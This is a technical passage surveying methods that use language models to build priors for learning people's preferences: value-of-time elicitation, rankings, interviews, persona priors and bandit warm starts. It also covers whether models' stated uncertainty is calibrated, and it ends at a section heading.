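One prompt describes a traveller from the Swiss survey, a woman aged 39 to 54 with an income of 50,000 to 100,000 francs, who commutes second class and pays her own fare. The language model has to return three numbers. The first is how many francs she would pay to save an hour of travel. The second is how much extra she would pay to take an ordinary train instead of Swissmetro, a proposed magnetic train, if both took the same time and cost the same. The third is the same comparison between a car and Swissmetro. The prompt specifies equal times and costs because the model might otherwise count Swissmetro's speed twice, once in the value of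 time and again in her preference for Swissmetro.

The conversion begins with a raw weight for each feature:

raw weight = δ × c × a / u

Here a is the model's answer and u converts its units, for example from hours to minutes. The sign δ is −1 for features that people pay to reduce, such as travel time, and +1 for the rest. The constant c is the utility of one unit of money, which Arcanjo and colleagues set to 1, and the raw weight on price is −c. If the model's answer is that the traveller would pay 30 francs to save an hour, her raw weight on time is −1 × 1 × 30/60 = −0.5 per minute, and her raw weight on price is −1 per franc.

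These weights have the right ratio but are far too large, since a fare difference of 10 francs would change utility by 10 and make her choice practically certain. The method therefore rescales them by how much each feature varies across the options in the survey:

normalised weight = raw weight × standard deviation of the feature / standard deviation of price

If the standard deviations are, say, 60 minutes and 50 francs, the weight on time becomes −0.5 × 60/50 = −0.6 and the weight on price becomes −1 × 50/50 = −1. The learner divides the features by the same standard deviations, so each weight gives the effect of a typical difference between options. In the original units, the traveller's weights are −0.01 per minute and −0.02 per franc, so she still values an hour at 30 francs.

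Suppose she chooses between an ordinary train at 40 francs and 120 minutes, a car at 60 francs and 90 minutes, and Swissmetro at 70 francs and 60 minutes. Their utilities are −2.0, −2.1 and −2.0, so the two trains each have a probability of 34% and the car has 31%. The trains are equally likely because Swissmetro costs 30 francs more than the ordinary train and saves an hour, which she is assumed to value at 30 francs. If the model's estimate had been 60 francs an hour, the probability of Swissmetro would be 45%. A liking for Swissmetro worth 10 francs would take 10/50 = 0.2 off the utility of the ordinary train. Since every answer is in francs, the method can add tastes for speed, comfort and novelty without further assumptions.

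These probabilities use only the centre of the prior. Around it, Agentic-Priors places a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 for every normalised weight and every person:

β ~ N(μ, σ²I), with σ = 1

The vector μ holds the normalised weights, and I is the identity matrix, so the prior treats the weights as independent. The spread does not come from the language model, because the ranges it gave when asked were far too narrow. Arcanjo and colleagues chose the value of 1, the method's only setting for prior strength, using real choices from 100 Swiss travellers whom they excluded from the test. They used the same value for all seven of their surveys, so the method needs no choice data for a new task.

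A standard deviation of 1 is wide enough to give a 16% probability that the Swiss commuter prefers higher fares and a 27% probability that she prefers longer journeys, all else being equal. An expert would probably object to these figures in the feedback stage of a SHELF session. A distribution that kept both weights negative would better represent the information from the model, but the wide normal distribution is simple, and a few real choices can move the estimate.

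The method also doesn't account for how consistently the person chooses. The price weight is −1 for everybody, so a traveller who always takes the cheapest option and one who barely looks at the fare start with the same sensitivity to price. They can differ only in their other weights. The −1 is also measured per standard deviation of fare, so the same person would get a different prior if the survey designer had picked a wider range of fares. If fares had a standard deviation of 100 francs instead of 50, the same answer of 30 francs an hour would give weights of −0.005 per minute and −0.01 per franc, making the traveller half as sensitive to both time and price. This scaling makes some sense, because survey designers usually choose price ranges that matter to the people they question.

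Asking for answers in money makes some mistakes easier to catch, because an analyst can compare 30 francs an hour with published values of time but could not do this with a weight of −0.6. The software repeats the question up to twice if an answer implies a normalised weight larger than 25, positive or negative, but bad answers can still pass this check. Gemma-3-12B, an older open model from Google, stated implausibly large amounts for travel and cars, and its priors had worse log-loss on both surveys than a prior centred on zero. Its successor did not have this problem.

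### Ratings when nothing has a price

In the public version of the bank survey, interest rates and annual fees appear only as levels such as low, medium and high, so nobody could say how much a customer would pay to get one level instead of another. Here Arcanjo and colleagues ask the model to rate each level from −100 to 100 against a baseline, where 0 means no difference. They divide the rating by 100 to get the raw weight. If the model rates a low annual fee at 80 compared with a high one, the low fee adds 0.8 to a card's utility. The customer would then choose the low-fee card over an otherwise identical high-fee card 69% of the time.

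The most extreme rating can move utility by only 1, so no single feature can raise the predicted probability of choosing a card above 73% when the cards are otherwise equal. But in Allenby, Rossi and McCulloch's hierarchical analysis of this survey, an out-of-state bank lowered the average customer's utility by 3.6. If the other features were equal, a customer with that weight would choose the out-of-state card less than 3% of the time, while the prediction from the lowest possible rating is 27%. The spread around the rating is wide enough for real choices to move the estimate past the limit, but before any choices are observed, the prior necessarily understates strong dislikes.

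Desirability ratings also have no outside standard to check them against, whereas analysts can compare a value of time with other studies. A model may use the middle of the scale for both weak and strong preferences. Ratings are a fallback for tasks without prices, and they capture the order of preferences more reliably than their strength.

### Ranking what matters

OPEN, an earlier method for recommending news that Handa and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes much less from the language model. It prompts GPT-4 for ten yes-or-no topics that may affect which articles people choose to read. GPT-4 must leave out topics on which a reader's preference would be obvious and rank the rest from most to least likely to be of interest. Participants saw topics including politics, technology, sports and cooking.

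OPEN turns the order into a prior whose spread depends on rank:

βᵢ ~ wᵢ × N(0, σ²), with wᵢ = 1.2 − 0.12i

The prior is centred on zero for every topic. A high rank means that readers probably have strong feelings about a topic, but it doesn't indicate whether a particular reader likes or dislikes it. If politics ranks first, then under the prior, a reader is equally likely to seek out political news or avoid it. OPEN therefore gives each article in a pair a probability of exactly 50% before the reader has answered any questions.

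Handa and colleagues do not state whether i starts at 0 or at 1. If it starts at 1, the multipliers run from 1.08 down to 0, so the tenth topic's prior has no spread and no number of answers can move its weight from zero. If it starts at 0, as counting does in many programming languages, the multipliers run from 1.2 down to 0.12 and every topic's weight can be learned. This is the more sensible reading, but the prior is still very uneven. The last topic has a tenth of the first one's standard deviation, so it takes 100 times as many answers to outweigh its prior.

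The ranking therefore affects both what OPEN asks and how quickly it learns about each topic. After every answer, OPEN picks the comparison that should most reduce its uncertainty about the weights, which favours topics with wide priors. If a reader's choices depended mainly on the tenth topic, OPEN would ask about other topics first, and would adjust the tenth topic's weight slowly even after asking about it. OPEN would do even worse for a reader who chooses articles for their humour or length, because those features are not on the list and so have no weights to learn.

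Rankings also leave out a lot of information. Handa and colleagues had participants rank the ten topics themselves, then converted the rankings into weights with simple formulas. These weights predicted participants' choices less well than the weights OPEN had learned from their answers. A person may know that science matters more to them than sport without knowing whether it matters slightly more or five times as much.

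### An interview before the first comparison

The three methods so far rely on what a language model can infer from a task description or a short profile. The model can also interview the person first. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* had already used free-form interviews for tasks such as recommending content, because people find it hard to put vague preferences into a precise instruction. Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026), in *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, use an interview to produce a prior for someone looking for a home, since few people move house often enough for a website to learn their tastes from past behaviour.

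In one design, the language model plays an estate agent and asks at most five questions. It then returns the minimum acceptable size and number of rooms, the maximum acceptable price and distance from the city centre, and a ranking of these features by importance. An alternative version returns numerical weights instead of the ranking.

The system next draws one set of weights, uses it to decide five comparisons between randomly chosen homes, and passes the results to the learner as though the home-seeker had supplied them. The home-seeker then answers 25 real comparisons. The learner is a Bayesian optimiser, which looks for the home with the highest utility and models utility as a flexible curve instead of a weighted sum. To keep this manageable, a neural network first compresses each home's 12 features into six numbers. Because the prior takes the form of answers, it counts for about five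 of the 30 comparisons.

When the model returns a ranking, the system draws the weights from

wᵢ ~ N(0, (sᵢ² / s²max) × 1/rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the feature's rank, sᵢ² is its variance across the listings, and s²max is the largest such variance. Eichelbeck and colleagues adapted this from OPEN, and it keeps OPEN's centre of zero. But the two systems use the distribution differently. OPEN works with many possible weights at once, so positive and negative values cancel until the reader answers. The housing system draws a single set and turns it into five definite answers. If a student tells the estate agent that low rent comes first, the draw for price is as likely to be positive as negative, and a positive draw produces a student who likes expensive flats.

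The variance term causes another problem if the software follows the printed formula and computes variances before putting the features on a common scale. In the Madrid listings, price has a standard deviation of about 417,000 euros, and the number of rooms has one of 1.2. The variance factor for rooms would then be about a hundred-billionth of the factor for price, a gap too large for any ranking of 12 features to offset. The five synthetic answers would depend almost entirely on price, with a random sign.

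Eichelbeck and colleagues tested the system on nearly 95,000 listings from Madrid and about 1,500 from Munich. They compared weights the model stated directly, weights drawn from its ranking, and a fixed, hand-written set that favoured low prices and large homes. The table gives the share of pairs that the learner ordered correctly after all the comparisons, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column shows results with the open model gpt-oss-120b in place of Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

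| Source of the five synthetic answers | Madrid | Munich | Madrid, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stated by the model | 0.488 ± 0.024 | 0.476 ± 0.053 | 0.558 ± 0.031 |
| Weights drawn from the model's ranking | 0.613 ± 0.024 | 0.569 ± 0.037 | 0.573 ± 0.026 |
| Weights written by hand | 0.605 ± 0.024 | 0.492 ± 0.221 | 0.565 ± 0.026 |

Eichelbeck and colleagues report in their abstract that priors based on rankings achieved 25% better accuracy, based on a comparison with directly stated weights in Madrid. The gain over handwritten weights there was less than one percentage point, well within the margin of error. This second comparison also favored the rankings, because their runs searched only within the home-seeker's personal limits, while the runs with handwritten weights used the much wider limits of the dataset. In Munich the rankings look better than the handwritten weights,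 but the result for the handwritten weights is too imprecise to support a conclusion.

In Madrid, the learner that started from directly stated weights did no better after 25 further answers than a random ordering, which scored 0.492. Its accuracy fell early and never recovered, which Eichelbeck and colleagues attribute to starting weights that were overconfident and wrong. But most of the difference disappeared with gpt-oss-120b, so the failure may be specific to one model rather than a general problem with asking for weights directly.

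In the tests, Gemini played four kinds of home-seeker in place of real people, including a student, a parent of two young children and someone sensitive to noise, each from a description of a few sentences. The model that supplied the prior read the same description and filled in the limits and the ranking from it, without an interview. The student's description explicitly lists a low price as the top priority, which is more than most people would volunteer in answer to five questions. The study shows that the parts of the system work together, but not how well an interview would capture what a real home-seeker wants.

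The limits need more care than the weights, because real answers can gradually correct a mistaken weight, but the optimiser searches only for homes inside the limits. If someone tells the estate agent that they need three rooms but would love a large flat with two, the system has no good way to find this out. A hard limit therefore acts as a prior that no amount of feedback can outweigh. SHELF facilitators test the limits they are given, and an interviewer could do the same by describing a home slightly over the stated budget.

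### What each method can bias

The four methods need different amounts of information about the person, and they protect different parts of the prior from the language model's mistakes.

| Method | Information about the person | What the language model decides | What it cannot bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoElicit | None, unless the researcher adds a profile | The centre and spread of each feature's weight | Constant terms |
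| Agentic-Priors | A short profile, which is optional | The centre of each weight relative to price | The spread, and the sensitivity to price |
| OPEN | None | The list of features and their relative spread | Whether the person likes or dislikes a feature |
| Housing interview with ranking | The person's own answers | The order of the features, and hard limits | The direction of each weight, which is random |

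A method that guesses the direction of someone's preferences can make useful predictions before they answer any questions, but the guess can be wrong. Given a profile of a 63-year-old Londoner with a free travel pass, Agentic-Priors may start with a prior that he likes buses. If he drives everywhere, his answers have to correct it. OPEN doesn't guess a direction, so it would avoid this mistake, but its predictions would be no better than chance until he answered a question. Nearly everyone prefers lower prices and shorter travel times, so not guessing the direction for these features loses useful information and prevents few errors.

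Profiles may matter less than this example suggests. Arcanjo and colleagues found that on most of their surveys, a prior based on the task description alone helped nearly as much as one that also used the profile. The model seems to contribute mainly general knowledge, such as how much Swiss travellers tend to pay to save an hour. If so, people with unusual tastes would gain most from an interview, because only their own words could reveal those tastes before the learner starts.

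The ranking formula discards much of that. One simulated home-seeker, a student, wants to live near a metro station, while another, who is sensitive to noise, wants to live far from one. If both ranked distance to the metro near the top, the system would draw their weights from the same distribution. Asking for a direction as well as a rank would distinguish them, and people can usually give a direction even if they cannot state a weight.

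None of the four methods elicits correlations between the weights. In the American car survey, Agentic-Priors elicits separate estimates of how much extra a buyer would pay for a plug-in hybrid and for a battery-electric car. If the buyer then picks a plug-in hybrid from a set that contains no battery-electric car, the learner raises its estimate for plug-in hybrids but not for battery-electric cars, although people who like one probably tend to like the other. A population prior estimated from other buyers' choices would include that correlation, so the learner would revise both estimates after a single choice.

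## Building a prior from simulated people and simulated choices

A prior built from simulated people can capture how preferences are related, unlike separate estimates of each weight, because each simulated person has a whole set of answers. The language model's task is also easier because it only has to predict what a described person would say or choose, and its training text contains many examples of people doing both.

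Researchers have used simulated answers in two ways. Some keep the simulated people separate and work out which of them a new user resembles. Others pool the simulated choices and train a learner on them before the first real user arrives.

### Treating a user as one of a list of personas

*Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) starts from a fixed list of personas, descriptions of people that a language model can answer as. Before any user arrives, the model supplies a probability for each possible answer to every question, for every persona. The learner then treats a new user as an unknown member of the list and gives each persona a weight, the probability that the user is that persona. The list and its starting weights are the prior.

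Each answer changes the weights by Bayes' rule:

p(θ | answers) ∝ p(θ) × μ(θ, 1) × μ(θ, 2) × … × μ(θ, t)

Here p(θ) is the starting weight of persona θ, and μ(θ, i) is the probability that this persona would give the answer the user gave to question i. To predict the answer to a new question x, the learner averages the personas' probabilities using the current weights:

P(user gives answer k to x) = Σ p(θ | answers) × P(persona θ gives answer k to x)

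The sum runs over all the personas. Because the list is finite, the learner can calculate both formulas exactly.

Suppose a list has three equally likely personas, who would say yes to a plug-in hybrid with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the user says yes. Multiplying each persona's starting weight of one third by its probability gives 0.300, 0.167 and 0.033. Dividing these by their total of 0.5 gives new weights of 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. Suppose the same personas would say yes to a battery-electric car with probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. The predicted probability that the user would say yes to one then rises from 50% to 63%, although the user hasn't been asked about battery-electric cars.

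The learner also uses the personas to decide what to ask. It measures its uncertainty about the answers it wants to predict by their entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one answer is certain and largest when all are equally likely. For each question x that it could ask next, it calculates

expected uncertainty = Σ P(user gives answer k to x) × uncertainty remaining after answer k

and asks the question with the lowest result. In the example, the entropy of the prediction about battery-electric cars is 0.693 at the start. Asking about plug-in hybrids would reduce it to 0.657, whichever answer the user gave. A question that all three personas would answer alike would leave it at 0.693, so the learner would not spend a turn on it.

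This rule looks only one question ahead. Wang and colleagues also tested asking every user the same set of questions, chosen in advance by a similar calculation.

### Tests on artificial and real respondents

The personas in these experiments come from Twin-2K-500, a dataset of 2,058 people in the United States who each answered more than 500 questions about their background, psychology and economic behaviour. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini each person's profile and asked how likely that person was to give each of the four possible answers to 91 questions, which produced about 187,000 sets of probabilities. The questions came from WorldValuesBench, a collection of survey responses about values and beliefs on subjects such as family, religion and work. The experiments therefore test the method on attitudes, not on choices between products.

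The task was to predict a person's answers to five randomly chosen questions after asking some of the other 86. For comparison, Wang and colleagues fitted four models from computerised adaptive testing, in which exam software chooses each question based on the answers so far. These models place each person on one or three numerical scales and use earlier respondents' answers to estimate how the answers to each question depend on a person's position.

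The researchers first tested the method on 100,000 artificial respondents, whose answers they drew from the personas' probabilities. After five questions chosen by looking one step ahead, the method's log-loss was 1.089, compared with 1.164 for the best conventional model. After 20 questions, it was 1.043, compared with 1.152. Assigning equal probability to all four answers gives a log-loss of 1.386. The method works well here, but each artificial respondent matches one of the personas by construction.

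Real respondents are a harder test, and Wang and colleagues used 70,767 for training and 17,692 for testing. The table gives the log-loss after different numbers of questions, with the strongest conventional model in the last row.

| Method | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personas, questions chosen one step ahead | 1.019 | 1.006 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Personas, fixed set of questions | 1.039 | 1.020 | 0.977 | 0.988 | 0.998 |
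| Personas, random questions | 1.033 | 1.022 | 1.010 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Conventional model with three scales | 1.044 | 1.033 | 1.015 | 1.011 | 1.006 |

The personas did slightly better in every column. A log-loss of 1.019 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 36.1% on the answer the person gave, compared with 35.2% for a log-loss of 1.044.

These results also depend on recorded human answers. For the tests on real respondents, Wang and colleagues fitted the starting weights to the answers of the 70,767 people in the training set, so personas that resembled few of them received little weight. The language model determined how each persona would answer, but the recorded data determined how common each persona was, so the prior is partly a population prior. The conventional models depend on such data more heavily because they cannot handle a question that nobody has answered yet, whereas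 a language model can supply probabilities for a new question immediately. But Wang and colleagues report no test on real people with equal starting weights, which a designer with no earlier users would have to use. They also omit the simplest baseline, predicting each answer from its frequency in the training set.

With the fixed set, predictions were better after 20 questions than after all 86. Wang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the prior. One likely source is the assumption that a user's answers are independent once the persona is known. If several questions about religion give much the same information, the learner counts it several times and may assign too much probability to the wrong personas.

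Choosing questions one step ahead worked best with five or ten questions, but the fixed set did better with 15. Wang and colleagues think the adaptive rule settles too early on personas that fit the first few answers. Its later questions then distinguish between those personas, when it might be better to check whether they are all wrong.

The method also depends on the model giving probabilities instead of single answers. In a further test on 10,000 respondents, Wang and colleagues gave each persona's most likely answer a probability of 90% and split the other 10% evenly among the remaining three. Each time a persona fails to match an answer, its weight falls by a factor of 27 relative to those that match, so the learner settles on a few personas almost at once. With adaptive questions, the log-loss after 20 questions rose from 0.984 to 1.399, which is worse than giving all four answers equal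 probability. Merging the 2,058 personas into 200 averaged ones made almost no difference, so many of the original personas must give similar answers. Simulated people do tend to differ from one another less than real people do.

### Users who match no persona

The weights are never negative and sum to one, so the prediction for any question lies between the personas' lowest and highest probabilities for that question. If no persona has more than an 80% chance of saying yes to a battery-electric car, the learner can never predict more than 80%, even for an enthusiast who has said yes every time.

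Unusual combinations of tastes cause more trouble. Suppose a list has only two personas, one that would say yes to 80% of train journeys and 80% of city breaks, and another that would say yes to 20% of each. A user who loves trains and dislikes cities says yes to ten train journeys and no to seven city breaks. Each yes multiplies the odds in favour of the first persona by four and each no divides them by four, so the odds end at 64 to 1. The learner then gives a 79% probability that the user will say yes to the next city break, even though the user has refused all seven so far. With ten answers of each kind, the odds would be even and both predictions would be 50%. More answers could never make the learner predict yes to trains and no to cities, because neither persona combines the two.

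A normal prior on utility weights doesn't have this limit because it gives some probability to every combination of weights, so the estimate can reach any of them with enough answers. A longer list of personas makes such gaps rarer, but it can still lack variety. All 2,058 personas in the experiments came from the United States, although the survey covers many countries. Wang and colleagues warn that predictions may be poor for groups that the list underrepresents, and that the model's answers for people in these groups may be stereotypes even when the list includes them.

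### How a linear bandit learns

Researchers usually handle pooled choices with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks an option for a user, observes the result and adjusts. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduced a version called LinUCB for choosing stories on Yahoo's front page. On recorded traffic, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored the features of readers and articles.

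A bandit sees a result only for the option it shows. If it always showed whatever currently looked best, it might never find out that something else was better, so LinUCB adds a bonus for options it knows little about. Each option has a list of features x, which can describe the user as well as the option. The learner keeps two running records: a matrix A, which measures how much it has seen of each feature, and a vector b, which adds up the features of options that earned a reward. With no data, A is the identity matrix I and b is zero. Each round has four steps:

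1. Estimate the weights: θ = A⁻¹b.
2. Score each available option: θᵀx + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x). The first term is the predicted reward. The second is the bonus, whose size the designer sets through α.
3. Show the option with the highest score and observe the reward r, for example 1 for a click and 0 for no click.
4. Update the records by adding xxᵀ to A and r times x to b.

Suppose a reader may like science or sport, there is one feature for each, and α is 1. Both kinds of article start with a score of 1, which is all bonus. The learner shows a science article and the reader clicks. The weight on science rises to 0.5 and the bonus falls to 0.71, for a score of 1.21. If the reader ignores the next science article, the weight falls to 0.33 and the score to 0.91. Sport still scores 1, so the learner tries it next.

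Li and colleagues note that this procedure has a Bayesian interpretation, in which θ is the mean of a normal posterior and A⁻¹ is its covariance. The starting values of A and b therefore define a prior, which a designer can change by adding data to them before the first user arrives.

### Simulated choices as a warm start

Alamdari, Cao and Wilson (2024), in *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge*, filled these records with simulated choices. This is a warm start, in which a learner begins with synthetic or older data instead of none. Their program draws a user's traits at random, describes that user in words, and has a language model pretend to be the user and choose between pairs of options. The full procedure presents each pair in both orders, because language models are sensitive to order. They asked for comparisons because the model's 0-to-100 scores hardly varied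 between options.

Comparisons reveal the order of a user's preferences but not how likely the user is to respond to each option. If a user would respond to option i with probability pᵢ and to option j with probability pⱼ, and a coin toss settles ties, then i wins a comparison with probability (1 + pᵢ − pⱼ)/2. An email with a 90% response rate would therefore beat one with a 70% rate in 60% of comparisons, and so would an email with a 30% rate against one with a 10% rate. Comparisons can thus identify the better email but can't predict how many people will reply.

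Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Jump Start or False Start?*, write out how the simulated choices enter the learner. If the rows of a matrix X hold the features of the simulated choices and a vector y holds their outcomes, then the starting records are

A₀ = XᵀX + τI and b₀ = Xᵀy

where τ is a constant that keeps the estimates stable when there are few rows. Real choices then add to the same records, so a simulated choice has exactly as much influence as a real one.

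Alamdari and colleagues ran two experiments, and the one on charity emails involved no real people. GPT-4o generated 1,000 donors and their "true" preferences among four styles of email. The researchers measured regret, the total reward lost by not making the best available choice in each round. Over 1,000 rounds, simulated choices from GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral Small reduced regret by 14% to 17% compared with a cold start. This shows that the simulated choices agree with the preferences GPT-4o generated for its fictional donors. Some of the gain may not reflect knowledge of donors, because the researchers used a large exploration bonus (α = 10) and any extra training data reduces the time a learner spends exploring. Training on a crude measure of similarity between donors and emails reduced regret by 6%.

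The other experiment used real choices from a July 2020 survey in which 1,970 Americans each compared five pairs of hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines. The vaccines differed in features such as efficacy, side effects and country of origin. A language model made choices for 10,000 invented respondents, and the learner trained on 20,000 of these simulated comparisons. The learner then predicted the real choices one at a time and learned from each. Swapping the two vaccines in a pair reverses the sign of every feature but leaves the bonus unchanged. The bonus was therefore the same for both vaccines and could not influence the predictions, so regret was the number of wrong predictions. Over the first 1,000 real choices, training on simulated choices from each of the four language models tested reduced regret by 19% to 20%.

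The advantage shrank as real data accumulated. With GPT-3.5, it was 19% after 1,000 real choices, 15% after 2,000 and 8% after all 9,855. After 1,000 choices, it was about 15% when the learner had only the respondents' demographic details or only their experiences and opinions of COVID-19 and vaccines.

Bayley and colleagues, who include two of the original authors, repeated the vaccine test and found that simulated choices reduced regret by 11.5% with GPT-4o and 9.5% with GPT-3.5, possibly over more choices than in the original test. With the same amount of synthetic data, GPT-4o's choices reduced regret by only 0.5% on a survey about immigration and 3.8% on one about holiday destinations, and some other models' choices increased it. Choices that GPT-3.5 produced about nine months earlier gave larger reductions on all three surveys. The same method can therefore produce a different prior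 after a model update, even if the model's name stays the same.

None of these figures measures how well a learner learns one person's preferences. The vaccine learner has a single set of weights for everybody. Its features multiply each recorded trait of a respondent by each difference between the two vaccines, so one weight might describe how much more older people care about efficacy. Two respondents with the same recorded traits would get the same predictions at any given moment, whatever each had chosen before. A surprising choice slightly changes the predictions for everyone with similar traits, and the learner keeps no separate record of the person who made it. The reduction of 19% to 20% is therefore evidence about predicting a population's choices from its traits.

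Shen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) modify this approach in *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations*. They have a language model fill gaps in user and item profiles before it simulates how users interact with items, and they let preferences vary with the time of day and the day of the week.

*LLM-PriorCB* (2026) uses a language model to estimate the reward of each option in a range of situations, all described in text, instead of simulating choices. It condenses these estimates into starting parameters for a version of LinUCB with separate weights for each option. After that, the learner updates only on observed rewards. On film ratings from MovieLens and on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants, this approach had lower regret than a cold start, the method of Alamdari and colleagues, and a language model that made the decisions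 itself. A new option can have an informative prior before anyone has tried it, because the language model needs only a description. But the weights are specific to options, not users, so here too a person's history matters only if the description of the situation includes it.

### How much simulated choices count for

To learn one person's preferences with a linear bandit, a designer could give each user a separate copy of A₀ and b₀. The more choices the language model simulates, the less each real choice would then change the learner's estimate. Suppose there is only one feature, so A and b are ordinary numbers, and τ is 1. If the model simulates ten choices and eight favour the feature, the learner starts with A = 11 and b = 8, which gives a weight of 8/11, or 0.73. Ten real choices against the feature lower it to 8/21, or 0.38. If the model simulates 1,000 choices and 800 favour the feature,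 the weight starts at 0.80, and the same ten real choices lower it only to 0.79.

Choosing the number of rows therefore sets the prior strength, though it looks like an ordinary decision about training data size. Alamdari and colleagues used 20 rows per simulated user for the charity emails and two for the vaccines. Extra rows repeat the same model's mistakes, but A₀ grows as though each row were independent evidence, and Bayley and colleagues found that the damage from wrong simulated choices tends to grow with it.

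Strength and quantity are easy to separate. Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, give each synthetic row a weight w between 0 and 1 and add w times xxᵀ to A and w times r times x to b. Then m rows count for m × w real choices. If the language model's predictions are consistently off in one direction, the share of that bias left in the estimate after n real choices is roughly

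mw / (n + mw)

With 1,000 rows and a weight of 0.01, the synthetic data count for ten real choices, and ten real choices halve the bias.

Pershin and colleagues add synthetic rows during learning rather than before it. After each round, GPT-4o-mini predicts the rewards of the options the learner did not show. In one run of 100 rounds of news recommendation, with a weight of 0.1, this reduced regret from 32 to 26 when they asked the model how likely the reader was to click on each article. A more abstract prompt about the "reward" of each option increased regret to 35. Differences of this size in a single run could be due to chance.

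Arcanjo and colleagues contrast their method, Agentic-Priors, with warm starts because a warm start uses the language model's information as training data and not as a prior over interpretable weights. The contrast is less sharp for a linear bandit, since A₀ and b₀ define a normal prior with mean A₀⁻¹b₀. But the spread of that prior depends on how many choices the model simulated, and it may not reflect how much information the model has about any particular person.

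In a persona prior, the speed of learning depends instead on how sharply the personas' answers differ. Suppose all 2,058 personas start with equal weights, and one is twice as likely as each of the others to give each of the user's answers. That persona holds half the total weight after about 11 answers. If it is only 10% more likely, it needs about 80. Each user has a separate set of weights, so one person's unusual answers do not affect predictions for anyone else. A linear bandit with a separate record for each user would also keep users separate. It could eventually learn a combination of tastes that no simulated person had, but with thousands of synthetic rows at full weight, few users would answer enough questions for that to happen.

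## Whether a language model's stated uncertainty can be trusted

The number of simulated choices is an arbitrary way to weight a prior. A designer could instead prompt the language model for a range that reflects its uncertainty, as a facilitator would ask an expert, and use that range to set the spread of the prior. This works only if the width of the model's stated ranges roughly matches the size of its errors.

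### Language models as SHELF experts

In 2025, the statistician John Paul Gosling had ten language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, estimate two quantities by answering the questions that SHELF facilitators ask human experts. The first was the length of the largest living giant squid, for which SHELF has an example dossier. The second was the percentage fall in UK mortality if fine-particle air pollution met the World Health Organization's guidelines. The models had to use only the supplied dossier, and Gosling ran each model five times for each quantity.

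Every model gave coherent, reasoned first judgements, which Gosling considers a dramatic improvement on late 2024. The final medians for the squid ranged from about 12 to 18 metres, much as they might among human experts with the same evidence. When the protocol asked the models to check and revise their answers, about half sometimes changed their numbers in ways that contradicted their own reasoning, and one did so consistently. Human experts use this step to notice when a curve misrepresents their view. With a language model, an analyst should compare each revision with the reason given for it, and keep the first answer if the two conflict.

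Several of SHELF's other steps are easy to use with a language model. An analyst can give the model a dossier, an exact definition and a request for quartiles, and can start a new session for each question so that the prompt contains no earlier numbers. Restricting the model to the dossier is harder, because nobody can check whether a model trained on text about giant squid is also using that text. Gosling's test shows that models can mostly follow the protocol, but it can't show whether their ranges are the right width, because nobody knows the true answer to either of his questions.

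In *Had enough of experts?*, Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) tested whether the protocol changes the answers. They reused questions from an earlier study in which six psychology researchers described typical effect sizes and correlations in their specialisms. They asked several language models to answer as an expert, a conference of experts or a non-expert, with and without mentioning SHELF. For effect sizes, some models put more probability on extreme values when the prompt mentioned SHELF or an expert role, but Mistral-7B gave the same shape of distribution every time. For correlations, the models' priors had little in common with the psychologists'. GPT-4 gave a symmetric curve with one peak, while the others put most of the probability at the two ends, much like the U-shaped curves that GSK got from experts who had misunderstood quartiles.

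Selby and colleagues also asked language models for Beta distributions on 25 questions about proportions, in fields such as healthcare and marketing. The answers differed more between models than between tasks. The GPT models were consistently more confident than the Llama models, and Mistral-7B occasionally returned a first parameter of 1,000 or more. A learner would treat such a prior as more than a thousand observed answers. These models are now old, but the results show why an analyst should calculate how many observed answers a stated distribution is equivalent to before using it.

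### Several answers are not a panel

SHELF, Delphi and the classical model all draw on several experts, and software can easily imitate this. The R package ElicitationWizard sends a question to several language models in parallel, then averages their distributions or runs Delphi rounds.

The package offers six models as experts, but they come from about four families, since MedGemma is a medical version of Gemma and the DeepSeek model is a Llama model that DeepSeek retrained. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026), which elicited priors from six models in two modes each, warns against counting the twelve model-mode combinations as independent sources. Two of the models were smaller versions of others, all three providers train on overlapping web text, and every model received the same prompt.

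Repeated answers from a single model are even less independent. Suppose a model's estimates of travellers' value of time are typically off by 12 francs an hour, and its answers about the same traveller vary by 2 francs from run to run. Averaging eight runs reduces the random variation to 0.7 francs but does not reduce the 12-franc error. The errors of any two runs have a correlation of 144/148, or 0.97, so by the formula for correlated judges, eight runs provide as much information as 1.02 independent ones. An analyst who used the spread of the answers to measure the model's uncertainty would estimate it at 2 francs, a sixth of the true figure.

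Language models often give stable answers across runs, but this stability is weak evidence of accuracy. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) gave open models descriptions of travellers of various ages and education levels and asked how likely each traveller was to fly to each of 300 American airports. A model's five most likely destinations usually stabilised after a few runs. But two Llama models, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, agreed on the most likely destination for only 30% of the 20 travellers, and their top five destinations overlapped by 12% on average. The study did not compare the answers with real travellers' preferences, so it cannot show which model was more accurate.

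Arcanjo and colleagues repeated their elicitation on the Swiss travel survey with seven other open models. Before any feedback, all but Gemma-3-12B came within two percentage points of the original model's accuracy. Log-loss varied more, and was up to 0.10 worse. The choice of model therefore affected the confidence of the predictions more than which option a traveller was predicted to prefer. Agreement between models could reflect shared knowledge or a shared mistake, and only comparing their predictions with people's real choices can distinguish the two.

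### How often stated ranges contain the truth

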